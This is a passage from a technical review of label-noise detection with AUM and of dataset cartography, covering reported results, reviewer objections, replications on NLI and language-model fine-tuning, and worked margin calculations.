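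Pleiss and colleagues then discarded the flagged examples and trained a new ResNet-32 on the rest. The table gives the error, in per cent, on correctly labelled test images for some of the methods they compared. "Clean data only" means training on just the examples that kept their original labels.

| Method | CIFAR-10, 20% noise | CIFAR-10, 40% | CIFAR-10, 80% | CIFAR-100, 20% noise | CIFAR-100, 40% | CIFAR-100, 80% |
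|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 25.0 | 43.3 | 83.4 | 50.4 | 62.5 | 91.8 |
| Random weights | 16.5 | 22.8 | 55.6 | 43.0 | 51.2 | 83.7 |
| Co-teaching | 11.2 | 13.5 | 80.7 | 35.9 | 39.8 | 89.1 |
| INCV | 10.5 | 13.2 | 46.7 | 41.4 | 44.6 | 76.3 |
| AUM | 9.8 | 12.5 | 45.6 | 34.5 | 38.7 | 68.3 |
| Clean data only | 9.0 | 9.7 | 12.6 | 35.5 | 39.0 | 55.1 |

AUM has the lowest error of the practical methods in every column. At 40% noise on CIFAR-10, it cuts the error from 43.3% to 12.5%, compared with 9.7% for clean data. Pleiss and colleagues describe this as recovering clean-data performance, which slightly overstates the result because a gap of 2.8 points remains.

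The comparison with standard training makes every method in the table look better than it should, because the standard network trains to the last epoch, by which time it has memorised many wrong labels. Even the "random weights" method, which gives each example a new random weight every epoch without identifying any mislabelled ones, lowers the error from 43.3% to 22.8%. Pleiss and colleagues never stop training early because they assume no clean validation data, but held-out data with noisy labels can also be used to choose a stopping point. INCV is a better baseline, and AUM beats it by only about one percentage point or less on CIFAR-10 and by 6 to 8 points on CIFAR-100.

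On CIFAR-100 at 20% and 40% noise, AUM does slightly better than training on clean data, and on Tiny ImageNet it does so at every noise rate up to 60%. This is probably because "clean" means only that nobody changed the labels. The original datasets already contain ambiguous and mislabelled images, and AUM removes some of those too. Co-teaching, which uses a second network to pick out high-loss examples, comes close to AUM at moderate noise but has to be told the noise rate.

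### Cleaning real datasets

Nobody knows which labels are wrong in real datasets, so Pleiss and colleagues could only check whether the test error fell after they removed the flagged examples. The labels in WebVision50 and Clothing1M come from web searches. Clothing1M contains clothing photographs in 14 categories, and Clothing100K is a 100,000-image sample of it. The remaining datasets are the standard ones with no planted label errors. Test errors are again in per cent.

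| Dataset | Share removed | Error with all data | Error after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebVision50 | 17.8% | 21.4 | 19.8 |
| Clothing100K | 16.7% | 35.8 | 33.5 |
| Clothing1M | 10.7% | 33.5 | 29.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3.0% | 8.1 | 7.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | 13.0% | 33.0 | 31.8 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 19.9% | 49.3 | 48.6 |
| ImageNet | 2.7% | 24.2 | 24.4 |

For Tiny ImageNet, Pleiss and colleagues give 19.9% in their table of results but 24% in the text, and they don't explain the difference.

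The gains are far smaller than with planted errors. The CIFAR-100 result is fairly solid because it averages four runs, and the 1.2-point drop is several times the spread between them. The figures for WebVision50, the clothing datasets and ImageNet come from single runs. The 0.2-point rise on ImageNet is probably noise, so removal seems to have made no difference there. Pleiss and colleagues attribute this to ImageNet's careful annotation. For Clothing1M, they had first reported a smaller gain, from 31.1% to 29.0%.

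The other detectors did worse than AUM on most of these datasets. INCV discarded 27.4% of CIFAR-100, most likely including hard but correct examples, and raised the error from 33.0% to 38.2%. Arazo and colleagues' method, without one of its usual data-mixing steps, raised the error on ImageNet from 24.2% to 32.0%. On Clothing100K, however, INCV did slightly better than AUM, with an error of 33.3%.

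A further experiment on CIFAR-100 supports the choice of threshold. Pleiss and colleagues removed varying amounts of data, either at random or starting with the lowest AUM. Removing any amount at random raised the error, while removal by AUM lowered it up to the 99th-percentile threshold and raised it after that.

They conclude that AUM mostly removes mislabelled images and few useful ones. A lower test error doesn't establish that, because removing correctly labelled but confusing images could also reduce the error. On unmodified CIFAR-100, Li and colleagues found that AUM flagged 13% of the examples, confident learning 4.6% and their own detector 1.0%. That detector tends to miss mix-ups between similar classes, so 1.0% is probably too low, but it is doubtful that most of the 13% are mislabelled.

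AUM flagged 16.7% of the clothing sample but only 10.7% of the full million images, although the sample comes from the same collection. Pleiss and colleagues suggest that networks need more training to memorise a large dataset, which may make its wrong labels harder to pick out. The training schedule may also be a cause, since they computed AUM over 60 epochs for the sample and 30 for the full set.

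### Why systematic errors slip through

The procedure works poorly when there are many wrong labels and they follow a pattern. Pleiss and colleagues tested this by putting the classes in a fixed order and moving some of each class's labels to the next class. With 20% of the labels moved, AUM did well on CIFAR-10, with an error of 10.3% against 23.7% for standard training. With 40% moved, its error was 41.3%, hardly better than the 43.7% of standard training. L_DMI, a loss function designed to resist label noise, had an error of 16.0%, and INCV had 20.2%. Even random weights did better than AUM, with an error of 34.8%.

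The result was similar on CIFAR-100 at 40% noise, where AUM reduced the error from 61.8% to only 59.8%, while INCV reduced it to 55.6%. L_DMI, the best method on the other dataset, failed to train on CIFAR-100. AUM's precision and recall were both high at 20% noise, but its recall fell at 30% and 40% because it flagged too few examples, leaving most of the mislabelled ones in the training set.

The threshold samples cause this, as a short calculation shows. It extends the earlier case of birds labelled DOG, in which the network at first learns only how often each label occurs among similar photographs. If we add the made-up class to a ten-class dataset in which 40% of the labels are wrong, it gets 1/11 of the birds, or 9.1%. Of the rest, 60% keep the label BIRD, or 54.5% of all the birds. The other 36.4% have wrong labels. Uniform noise spreads these over nine classes at 4.0% each, while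 asymmetric noise puts them all in one class, say DOG.

If the network's probabilities match these shares, each margin is the logarithm of the label's share divided by the largest other share.

| Label on the photograph | Share, uniform noise | Margin, uniform noise | Share, asymmetric noise | Margin, asymmetric noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIRD | 54.5% | 1.79 | 54.5% | 0.41 |
| Made-up class | 9.1% | −1.79 | 9.1% | −1.79 |
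| A wrong real class | 4.0% | −2.60 | 36.4% | −0.41 |

Under uniform noise, the mislabelled birds are below the threshold samples and the correctly labelled ones are far above, so the threshold catches the errors. Under asymmetric noise, the mislabelled birds move up to −0.41 but the threshold samples are still at −1.79, so a threshold near −1.79 misses most of the errors.

For any noise rate $p$ and number of classes $c$, the typical mislabelled example's margin minus the typical threshold sample's margin is

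$$\log\frac{pc}{c-1} \ \text{(uniform noise)}, \qquad \log(pc) \ \text{(asymmetric noise)}.$$

Under uniform noise, this difference is negative as long as the right label is still more common than any single wrong one, which is roughly the minimum any method needs. Under asymmetric noise, it turns positive once $p$ exceeds $1/c$, or 10% with ten classes. At 20% noise on CIFAR-10, the difference is 0.69. AUM still worked there, presumably because individual AUMs vary and the 99th percentile is well above the typical threshold sample. At 40%, the difference is 1.39, which is too large for the 99th percentile to make up for.

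This estimate gives the direction of the problem but not an exact limit, because real networks don't reproduce label frequencies exactly and begin to memorise before they have finished learning those frequencies. For CIFAR-100 with 20% asymmetric noise, the estimated difference is 3.0, which suggests AUM would fail, yet it still reduced the error from 47.1% to 40.3%.

A better-placed threshold could in principle help in some of these cases, because the mislabelled birds still rank below the correct ones. Pickler, Kamassury and Silva (2025), in *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods*, tested the ranking alone by flagging exactly as many examples as there were wrong labels. With 20% asymmetric noise on CIFAR-10, AUM missed 8.3% of the wrong labels, not much more than the 7.1% under uniform noise. On CIFAR-100 it missed 22.2% and 9.0%, so asymmetric noise makes the ranking itself worse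 when there are many classes. At 40% asymmetric noise, the margins of correct and mislabelled birds in the table are only 0.8 apart, compared with 4.4 under uniform noise, and no threshold would separate them cleanly.

*Mislabeled examples detection viewed as probing machine learning models* (2024) states the general assumption that the noise the made-up class adds must resemble the noise already in the data. Pleiss and colleagues accept that threshold samples built for asymmetric noise might work better, but they don't try any. Building such samples requires knowing which classes people confuse, and the procedure is most useful when that isn't known.

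### What the reviewers objected to

Four reviewers assessed the paper by Pleiss and colleagues for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS 2020, and several of their objections were about the threshold.

One reviewer pointed out that the made-up class has no genuine members for the network to learn from, so the threshold samples' logits will be biased. Pleiss and colleagues answered that this is the purpose of the class. Because no photograph belongs to it, a network can produce a large logit for it only by memorising, just as with a wrong label. This reasoning works for a single photograph, but the threshold samples all share one label, so the network can learn how common that label is and give every photograph some probability for it. The reviewer was therefore right about the bias. Under uniform noise it is mild and even useful, because it raises the threshold slightly above the typical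 error. Under heavy asymmetric noise the threshold ends up too low.

Another reviewer read the paper as claiming that non-uniform noise is rare in practice, and cited Clothing1M as a counterexample. Pleiss and colleagues replied that they had meant only the extreme case of 40% noise between fixed pairs of classes, and that AUM had reduced the error on real datasets with non-uniform noise. Their results support the second point. But the 40% test is a more extreme version of what happens in real data, where people also tend to confuse particular pairs of classes. Annotators can mix up two classes almost half the time even when a dataset's overall noise is moderate, and AUM's average results wouldn't reveal a failure confined to those two classes.

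The first reviewer also asked whether removing examples might unbalance the classes. Pleiss and colleagues found that AUM removed between 109 and 828 examples per class in WebVision50. Labels such as GOLDFISH were more reliable than labels such as WATER OUZEL, a kind of bird. They argued that AUM was unlikely to have created a new problem, because the class sizes already ranged from 701 to 5,688. This doesn't quite answer the question, because the ranges alone don't show whether small classes lose a larger share of their examples than big ones.

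The method might flag correctly labelled photographs from small classes as mislabelled. The made-up class is as large as the average class, so it is larger than the small ones. A correctly labelled photograph from a small class may have few similar photographs to raise its AUM, which could then be as low as a threshold sample's. Pleiss and colleagues thought that the number of threshold samples might need adjusting for extremely unbalanced data.

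A reviewer noted that the best methods classified about 73% of Clothing1M's test images correctly, while AUM had reached 67% on the 100,000-image sample. Pleiss and colleagues replied that they had lacked the computing resources for the full dataset, and later added results for it. AUM's error there was 29.6%, an accuracy of 70.4%, which is still below the best methods. The researchers didn't claim that AUM beat those methods, and stressed that it helps on both noisy and fairly clean datasets.

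Reviewers also disagreed about whether the idea was new enough, since margins have a long history in machine learning. According to the meta-review of the paper by Pleiss and colleagues, one reviewer argued strongly that simple and effective methods deserve publication, and the conference accepted the paper as a straightforward approach to an important problem.

### Later uses and changes

A made-up class works less well when there are only two real ones. In *Training Dynamic based data filtering may not work for NLP datasets*, Talukdar, Dagar and colleagues (2021) applied the procedure to SST-2, which labels phrases from film reviews as positive or negative, and CoLA, which labels sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical. Removing everything below the 99th-percentile threshold consistently gave worse results than removing nothing. They concluded that the threshold discarded too many correctly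 labelled sentences, and chose the percentile by trial and error instead.

They attribute the problem to the nature of text. CoLA contains groups of nearly identical sentences, such as a dozen about a boy playing the piano, and if most of a group has one label, correctly labelled sentences with the other label get low AUMs. The number of classes may matter too. With two classes, the $N/(c+1)$ threshold samples make up a third of the training set. By the same calculation as for the birds, a typical threshold sample in a dataset with few errors has a margin of about $-\log c$, which is −4.6 with 100 classes, −2.3 with ten and −0.7 with two. With two classes, the 99th percentile could therefore easily be above zero, and the procedure would then flag sentences that the network classifies correctly for much of its training.

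One advantage of having only two classes is that the correct replacement for a wrong label is obvious. Talukdar and colleagues flipped 40% of the SST-2 labels and used the 90th percentile as the threshold. Deleting the flagged phrases raised accuracy from 82.7% to 84.3%, while switching their labels raised it to 86.0%. With 20% of the labels flipped, each method raised accuracy by only about half a percentage point.

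Sosea and Caragea (2023), in *MarginMatch*, use the made-up class to filter out labels that the network itself has probably got wrong. They train on a few labelled images and many unlabelled ones, for which the network supplies provisional labels. They assign 5% of the unlabelled images to the made-up class and recompute the threshold throughout training, as the 95th percentile of those images' average margins so far. The network learns from an unlabelled image only while the average margin for the image's provisional label is above the threshold and the network's current prediction for the image is confident enough.

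With four labelled images per class on CIFAR-100, Sosea and Caragea's method had a test error of 37.0%, compared with 40.0% for FlexMatch, a similar method without the margin test. They meant to give recent margins more weight than old ones, but with the setting they chose, their printed formula is almost the same as a plain average.

*On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images* keeps the made-up class and its size but changes both the score and the threshold. The score adds up the entropy of the predictions over all epochs, counting an epoch as positive when the network predicts the gold label and negative when it doesn't. The threshold is the *mean* score of the made-up class, which is lower than the 99th percentile, so the method flags fewer examples. If the scores are symmetric, about half the examples in the made-up class would pass as correctly labelled. The paper acknowledges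 that the choice is partly heuristic. The method works with networks that match images to text, so the made-up class also needs a description. For skin photographs, this is an image "showing other lesions".

In its tests on three collections of medical images with planted errors, the new score beat AUM in all 30 settings, and AUM came second of the 11 methods in 22 of them. On human labelling errors in CIFAR-100, the new score had an F1 of 0.814 and AUM had 0.745, and three other methods also beat AUM. Some of the advantage seems to come from the image-text network. With an ordinary ResNet-50, the new score did about as well as AUM on skin photographs when 20% or 30% of the labels were wrong in realistic ways, though it was still clearly better at 40% and 50%.

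Li and colleagues compare each example with itself under two labels, so they need no threshold or held-out data. They compute the pattern of weight changes that the example would cause with its gold label, find the other class whose typical pattern is most similar, and recompute the example's pattern with that class as the label. They flag the example if the new pattern matches the new class's typical pattern better than the original pattern matches the gold class's. The method needs only the finished network, so it can be used without a training log. It still misses errors, and on the noisiest human labels for CIFAR-10, where 39.4% of the sample was wrong, it flagged 28.9%.

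## How dataset cartography maps examples by confidence and variability

AUM gives each training example one number. Dataset cartography gives it two, which separate examples that the model never fits from those it fits only part of the time. Both come from the probability $p_y^{(t)}$ that the model assigns to the gold label at the end of epoch $t$. Over $T$ epochs, confidence is the mean of this probability and variability is its standard deviation:

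$$\mu = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p_y^{(t)}, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\bigl(p_y^{(t)} - \mu\bigr)^2}$$

Swayamdipta and colleagues add a coarser measure, correctness, which is the fraction of epochs in which the model predicts the gold label. With six epochs, it can take only seven values. A data map plots each training example as a point, with variability on the horizontal axis, confidence on the vertical axis and colour showing correctness.

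The invented logits for the three photographs labelled DOG give these values:

| Photograph | Probability of DOG, epochs 1 to 5 | Confidence | Variability | Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Golden retriever | 0.67, 0.94, 0.98, 0.99, 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.13 | 1.0 |
| Dog of an uncommon breed | 0.21, 0.67, 0.24, 0.71, 0.94 | 0.55 | 0.28 | 0.6 |
| Bird | 0.21, 0.02, 0.05, 0.12, 0.72 | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.2 |

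Examples at the top left of the map, with high confidence and low variability, are called easy-to-learn. Those at the bottom left, with low confidence and low variability, are called hard-to-learn, and those on the right, with high variability, are called ambiguous. The retriever is easy-to-learn and the uncommon dog is ambiguous, but the mislabelled bird doesn't fit clearly into any of the three regions. Its confidence is low, but its variability is almost as high as the uncommon dog's because the network memorised the label in the last epoch. If training had stopped one epoch earlier, the bird would have had a confidence of 0.10 and a variability of 0.07, making it clearly hard-to-learn.

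To select a group of a certain size, Swayamdipta and colleagues rank all the examples by one measure rather than setting numerical borders between the regions. The "ambiguous" third has the highest variability, and the "hard-to-learn" third has the lowest confidence, whatever its variability. Poesina, Caragea and Ionescu (2024) point out in *A Novel Cartography-Based Curriculum Learning Method Applied on RoNLI* that groups made this way can overlap and leave some examples out. In their Romanian dataset, the hard-to-learn third contained all 2,592 sentence pairs of one class, and 967 of those pairs were also in the ambiguous third.

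### Why the map is curved

Every data map has roughly the same outline, an arch lying on its side. Variability is low at the top and bottom and can be high only in the middle. This follows from arithmetic. A probability $p$ lies between 0 and 1, so $p^2$ is never larger than $p$, and the mean of $p^2$ is at most $\mu$. Therefore

$$\sigma^2 = \overline{p^2} - \mu^2 \le \mu - \mu^2, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \sigma \le \sqrt{\mu(1-\mu)}.$$

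An example with a confidence of 0.5 can have a variability of up to 0.5. The limit falls to 0.3 at a confidence of 0.9 and to 0.14 at 0.98. Swayamdipta and colleagues found the same bell shape on one dataset with several weaker models, including one that ignores word order. The bell shape therefore shows little about a dataset, while the number of examples in each area under the bell is informative.

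An example reaches the maximum variability for its confidence only if the model gives its label a probability of 0 or 1 at every epoch. For example, one example might have the probabilities 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 and another 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1. The model learned the first halfway through training, but repeatedly learned and forgot the second. Confidence and variability don't depend on the order of the epochs, so both measures are 0.5 for each example and the map places them at the same point.

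Variability can also fail to reflect a model's indecision. If a model choosing between two answers gives the gold label a probability of 0.5 at every epoch, it is completely undecided, but the example's variability is zero. The example sits halfway up the left edge of the map, outside the three named regions.

### Examples from each region

Swayamdipta and colleagues mapped four English datasets. The largest is SNLI, with about 549,000 sentence pairs for training. Its task is natural language inference, deciding whether, if the first sentence is true, the second must be true (entailment), can't be true (contradiction), or could be either (neutral).

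One easy-to-learn example pairs the sentence "A girl sits with excavating tools examining a rock" with "Two men writing a draft of a speech", and its gold label is contradiction. The two sentences have so little in common that the model can classify the pair with little reasoning.

One hard-to-learn example pairs "Pedestrians walking down the street passing The Temple Bar" with "The pedestrians are outside". Its gold label is contradiction, but it should be entailment.

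In one ambiguous pair, the first sentence is "A mom is feeding two babies" and the second describes a mother giving her children carrots. The gold label is contradiction, but Swayamdipta and colleagues would have chosen neutral, presumably because the first sentence doesn't say what the babies are eating. So wrong labels appear in the ambiguous region as well as the hard-to-learn one.

The great majority of SNLI examples are easy-to-learn. The hard-to-learn region is much emptier in WinoGrande, a set of about 40,000 sentences, each with a blank for the model to fill with one of two options. Swayamdipta and colleagues suggest this is because WinoGrande's labels went through rigorous checks after annotation.

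### Training on a third of the data

The best-known result in the 2020 paper is about which examples are worth training on. Swayamdipta and colleagues first fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a language model pretrained on large amounts of text, on each full dataset for five or six epochs and drew that dataset's map. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original RoBERTa-large on only a third of the examples.

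Besides WinoGrande and SNLI, they used MultiNLI, which has the same task as SNLI but more varied text, and QNLI, where the model decides whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. They tested each model on held-out data from the same source (in distribution) and on a separately built test (out of distribution). The separate tests were WSC for WinoGrande, NLI Diagnostics for SNLI and MultiNLI, and, for QNLI, Adversarial SQuAD, which adds distracting sentences. Each cell gives the per cent accuracy in distribution, then out of distribution.

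| Training data | WinoGrande | SNLI | MultiNLI | QNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 79.7 / 86.0 | 92.0 / 61.8 | 90.2 / 65.0 | 93.7 / 81.7 |
| Random third | 73.3 / 85.6 | 91.3 / 60.4 | 89.8 / 64.6 | 92.7 / 78.3 |
| Hard-to-learn third | 77.9 / 87.2 | 91.8 / 62.0 | 89.5 / 65.3 | 93.3 / 83.3 |
| Ambiguous third | 78.7 / 87.6 | 92.2 / 63.5 | 90.1 / 66.9 | 93.8 / 83.9 |

Models trained on the ambiguous third did better than models trained on the full dataset on all four out-of-distribution tests, and lost at most one point in distribution. On WinoGrande, training on the third with the highest confidence gave worse results than training on a random third, with 69.4% accuracy in distribution and 83.9% out of distribution.

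The evidence is strongest for QNLI, because Adversarial SQuAD has 5,324 questions and a gain of 2.2 points means about 117 more correct answers. WSC has only 424 questions, so the gain from 86.0% to 87.6% means about seven more. Training on a random third of the data came within 0.4 points of training on all of it, so accuracy on WSC barely depends on the amount of training data. NLI Diagnostics has 1,105 questions, and the figures for SNLI and MultiNLI are the best of three runs rather than averages.

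The in-distribution gap between the ambiguous and random thirds is largest on WinoGrande, at 5.4 points. Its evaluation questions had gone through AFLite, a filter that removes questions simple classifiers can answer. This filtering probably favours models trained on difficult examples. A model trained on a third of WinoGrande selected by AFLite scored 76.8% in distribution and 86.6% on WSC, both below the scores of the model trained on the ambiguous third.

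The procedure saves no computation overall, since drawing the map requires training on the full dataset first.

*WANLI* (2022), a paper on building new inference datasets, suggests why ambiguous examples might help. Datasets contain shortcuts. If most pairs containing "not" are labeled contradiction, for example, a model can score well by looking for "not". Pairs that break the shortcut take more epochs to learn, so they have higher variability. A model trained mainly on these pairs can't rely on the shortcut. This would explain why the gains appear mostly on tests from other sources, where the shortcuts are less likely to work.

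### Why easy examples still matter

Training on only the most ambiguous examples can fail if the selection is too small. Swayamdipta and colleagues trained models on the most ambiguous 50%, 33%, 25%, 17%, 10%, 5% and 1% of WinoGrande. The models performed well on both kinds of test with 25% or more of the data, but did no better than chance with 17% or less, even after several random restarts.

Large models often fail to train on small datasets, but size can't fully explain the failures on ambiguous subsets, because random subsets of the same sizes worked until they shrank to 1% of the data. The 17% ambiguous subset had nearly 7,000 examples. When the researchers replaced a tenth of it with easy-to-learn examples, training succeeded, and the model had higher in-distribution accuracy than one trained on a random subset of the same size. Its out-of-distribution accuracy was equal or lower,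 and replacing too many examples reduced accuracy on both tests. The researchers left the best proportion of easy-to-learn examples as an open problem.

Later work on larger language models also finds that the best difficulty for training examples depends on the amount of data. *Data Difficulty and the Generalization–Extrapolation Tradeoff in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that removing hard examples helps when there is little training data, and removing easy ones helps when there is a lot.

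### Replications and failures

The selection results date from 2020, and much stronger models have since replaced RoBERTa-large. Several groups have tried similar selection elsewhere, with mixed results.

Bishnu and Gondoputro (2022), in *Evaluating and Crafting Datasets Effective for Deep Learning With Data Maps*, reran the SNLI experiment with DistilRoBERTa, a smaller version of RoBERTa. Training on the ambiguous third gave 88.9% accuracy on the SNLI test set, compared with 89.8% for all the data and 87.9% for a random third. They call this test set out-of-distribution, but it comes from the same source as the training data, so the result doesn't test the main benefit found in 2020, which was better out-of-distribution performance. Their remark that small ambiguous sets did worse refers to the 2020 experiments.

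Training on the hard-to-learn third gave only 58.6% accuracy, whereas in 2020 it had done nearly as well as training on the full dataset. Combining the hardest sixth with the most ambiguous sixth gave 40.2%, not far above the 33% that guessing would give. Bishnu and Gondoputro strongly suspect that mislabelled pairs are the cause, because they found several among the hard-to-learn examples. The hardest sixth probably has a higher share of them than the hardest third.

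Du, Gatt and Nguyen (2023), in *FTFT*, tested a stronger model, DeBERTaV3-Large, on MultiNLI. They used AdversarialNLI as the out-of-distribution test. People wrote its sentence pairs in three rounds to fool existing models. Du, Gatt and Nguyen made data maps with various models, but always trained DeBERTaV3-Large on the ambiguous third of the examples from each map. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

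| Training data | MultiNLI | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 91.2 | 59.9 | 45.1 | 42.1 |
| Ambiguous third, map from DeBERTaV3-Large | 90.9 | 59.0 | 46.1 | 41.9 |
| Ambiguous third, map from BERT-Large | 89.4 | 62.0 | 48.6 | 44.7 |
| Ambiguous third, map from ELECTRA-Small | 90.8 | 50.7 | 39.9 | 37.1 |
| Ambiguous third, map from TinyBERT | 89.3 | 42.5 | 34.4 | 33.6 |

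The second row matches the 2020 procedure most closely, and it shows no clear gain over training on the full dataset. Du and colleagues had tuned the training settings for the full dataset, which may have put the ambiguous third at a disadvantage. With a map from the older BERT-Large, accuracy rose by two to four points in each round but fell by nearly two points on MultiNLI. With maps from the two weakest models, accuracy fell sharply.

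Their explanation for the failures is that a weak model learns the simple examples slowly, so their label probabilities climb over several epochs and have high variability. It never learns the difficult ones, whose probabilities stay low and steady. Its "ambiguous" third is therefore mostly simple examples. A more capable model fits the simple examples after one epoch and spends the rest of training on the difficult ones, which therefore have low confidence and high variability.

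When Du and colleagues made the "hard-to-learn" and "ambiguous" groups each half of the dataset instead of a third, the maps that worked left more than 46% of the examples outside both groups. Two halves that leave out that many examples must share the same number, so over 92% of each group was also in the other. With selections this large, the two groups can be nearly the same for a capable model, which may help explain why both did well in 2020.

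On the Romanian inference dataset, Poesina and colleagues matched the full dataset's accuracy of 73% by training on only the ambiguous third. But two of the four classes are rare, and the F1 score averaged equally across classes fell from 0.56 to 0.44. The ambiguous third had about the same proportion of rare classes as the full dataset, so the score probably fell because too few rare-class examples remained. Training on the hard-to-learn third gave an accuracy of only 31%. That third probably contains many labeling errors, because an automatic rule assigned the training labels based on linking phrases such as "in contrast".

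The ranking can also reverse. In *Harnessing Dataset Cartography for Improved Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, İnce, Zeraati and colleagues (2023) trained models from scratch to translate sentences into formal expressions, and tested them on new combinations of familiar parts. They used the average probability per output symbol in place of the gold label's probability. On CFQ, where the task is to turn questions into database queries, training on the ambiguous third gave 17.7%, compared with 34.0% for a random third, 36.6% for the hard-to-learn third and 38.7% for all the data. On COGS, where the task is to turn sentences into logical formulas, the hard-to-learn third gave 53.5%, compared with 42.5% for the full dataset and 3.3% for the ambiguous third.

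A program generated both datasets, so they don't have the human labelling errors found in SNLI. This may be why their hardest examples were so useful, though training from scratch and producing whole sequences could also have contributed. The results also depend on how the output is scored. With two other scoring methods, the ambiguous third of COGS reached 20.3% and 26.7%, compared with 18.7% for the random third.

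### Tests on newer language models

Stacey, Alazraki and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the OOD Performance of Closed-Source LLMs on NLI*, fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on 10,000 SNLI pairs. They couldn't compute variability because OpenAI's service doesn't reveal how predictions change during training. Instead, they replaced up to 1,500 pairs with others on which the fine-tuned model's final predictions were most uncertain. This raised average accuracy on six challenging test sets from 59.6% to 61.1%, a gain that was statistically significant with 20 runs but not with five. Accuracy stayed about the same on easier test sets.

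However, GPT-4o-mini scored 64.8% on the challenging sets without any fine-tuning, so choosing uncertain pairs recovered less than a third of the accuracy lost through fine-tuning on SNLI. RoBERTa-large scored only 42.6% on the same sets after training on all of SNLI. Stacey and colleagues conclude that models of its type are no longer suitable baselines for this kind of test, so the 2020 gains are also limited evidence about current models.

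For each method, they also checked 50 of the selected pairs by hand. Labels were wrong in 24% of the uncertain pairs and 54% of the pairs the model had misclassified, compared with 4% of ordinary SNLI pairs. Adding the misclassified pairs brought no improvement.

The most direct recent test of confidence and variability gave less favourable results. In *Rethinking Data Selection*, Pandia, Misra and Ettinger (2026) fine-tuned two small open language models, Llama 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B, on three sets of multiple-choice questions. They selected between 1% and 75% of the data by low confidence, high variability or one of three other difficulty scores. Random selection often did as well or better. High variability was consistently among the best methods on only one set, Social IQa, which covers everyday social situations.

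A later experiment used a broad mixture of 50,000 training examples covering many subjects. Trained on the most variable 1%, OLMo scored 7.5% on a set of difficult reasoning problems, compared with 47.4% when trained on a random 1%. At 5%, selecting by variability did slightly better than random selection, with 49.7% against 48.8%. The low score at 1% resembles the 2020 finding that training collapsed on small ambiguous subsets, although the collapse here came at a much smaller share of the data. On a programming test, selecting by variability did worse than random selection at most sizes, with 30.6% against 37.5% at a quarter of the data.

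Pandia and colleagues blame poor coverage, meaning that the most difficult examples come from too narrow a part of the dataset. They grouped similar examples into clusters and compared how each selected subset and the full dataset were distributed across them. Accuracy tended to be lower when the two distributions differed more, with correlations between −0.71 and −0.90. These correlations probably overstate the effect of coverage, because they combine subsets of different sizes, and larger subsets tend to be more representative and to produce more accurate models.

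A further experiment gives better support. Picking one example at random from each cluster did as well as random selection on the question sets, and better on most tests with the broad mixture. Picking the most difficult example from each cluster did not improve results and sometimes made them worse. For fine-tuning language models of this kind, there is now little reason to expect selecting by variability alone to beat random selection.

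### Finding wrong labels on the map

Swayamdipta and colleagues suspected that many hard-to-learn examples were mislabelled, so they flipped the labels of 1% of WinoGrande, about 400 examples, and retrained RoBERTa-large. They flipped only easy-to-learn examples because flipping a label that was already wrong could correct it. The flipped examples moved towards low confidence, and some also gained variability.

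*Dataset Cartography* then trained a simple linear classifier to recognise examples with flipped labels from confidence alone, using equal numbers of flipped and unflipped examples. On a similar balanced test set, its F1 score was 100%, compared with 70% for a classifier that used only variability. Confidence is therefore more useful than variability for finding wrong labels. It also largely agrees with AUM, since *DynClean* (2025) found that low-AUM examples in a dataset of labelled names were mainly in the hard-to-learn region.

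A perfect score on planted errors isn't very informative, because flipping the label of an easy example produces an unusually obvious mistake. Swayamdipta and colleagues therefore ran the confidence classifier on the original datasets, where it flagged 31 WinoGrande examples and about 15,000 SNLI pairs. Two of the researchers relabelled a sample of flagged and unflagged examples without seeing the gold labels or the classifier's predictions. In WinoGrande, 67% of the flagged examples were mislabelled or too ambiguous to label, compared with 13% of the unflagged ones. In SNLI, the figures were 76% and 4%.

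The paper describes sampling 50 examples from each group, but only 31 WinoGrande examples were available, so the 67% represents at most about 20 examples.

These figures also imply that the classifier missed most of the problems. In WinoGrande, it found about 20 mislabelled or ambiguous examples, but if 13% of the roughly 40,000 unflagged examples also have these problems, it missed about 5,000. For SNLI, the same calculation gives about 11,000 found and 21,000 missed. These estimates are very rough, since 4% of a sample of 50 is two pairs, but the gap in WinoGrande is too large to be explained by sampling error. A person checking the flagged examples would waste little time, but couldn't assume that the rest of the dataset is clean. In preliminary tests, removing the flagged WinoGrande examples made little difference to accuracy, as expected with so few.

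### What "ambiguous" refers to

Swayamdipta and colleagues tested whether people disagree about the examples the map calls ambiguous, which are those with high variability. They used SNLI's development set, where every sentence pair has labels from several annotators. They measured how often each annotator agreed with the majority of the others, and compared this with the pair's confidence and variability. Agreement was high for pairs with high confidence and often low for pairs with low confidence. Among pairs with similar confidence, variability gave little further information about agreement.

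"Ambiguous" describes the model's training history, so an ambiguous example may be clear to people. Sorting by confidence is a better way to find sentences that people dispute, though they will be mixed with mislabelled ones. The check left out the most disputed development pairs, because SNLI's creators had discarded those on which no label won a majority.

Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026) provide a partial check with images in *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*. About six people labeled each image, which was either a handwritten digit from MNIST or an artificial digit designed to be ambiguous, and they could answer "unsure". For networks trained on the majority label, the share of unsure annotators correlated with confidence at −0.34 to −0.47 and with variability at 0.25 to 0.46. It correlated more strongly with confidence in every case,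 though only slightly on MNIST.

This doesn't contradict the 2020 result, because Pavlovic and colleagues didn't compare images with similar confidence. Near the top of the arch, an example can have high variability only if its confidence drops, so anything that correlates with one measure will tend to correlate with the other. Their variability also has a different meaning. It mostly reflects disagreement between runs, because they combined the last five epochs of six separate runs, and the networks had almost stopped changing by then.

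Swayamdipta and colleagues interpret variability as the model's own uncertainty rather than uncertainty inherent in the example. To test this, they compared variability with an established measure of model uncertainty, which records how much a trained network's predictions change when random parts of it are switched off. On WinoGrande, the two had a correlation of 0.39. This supports a connection, but a fairly weak one, consistent with the fact that variability also rises when a model learns an example late and its confidence in the correct answer then stays high.

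## What AUM and data maps share and where they differ

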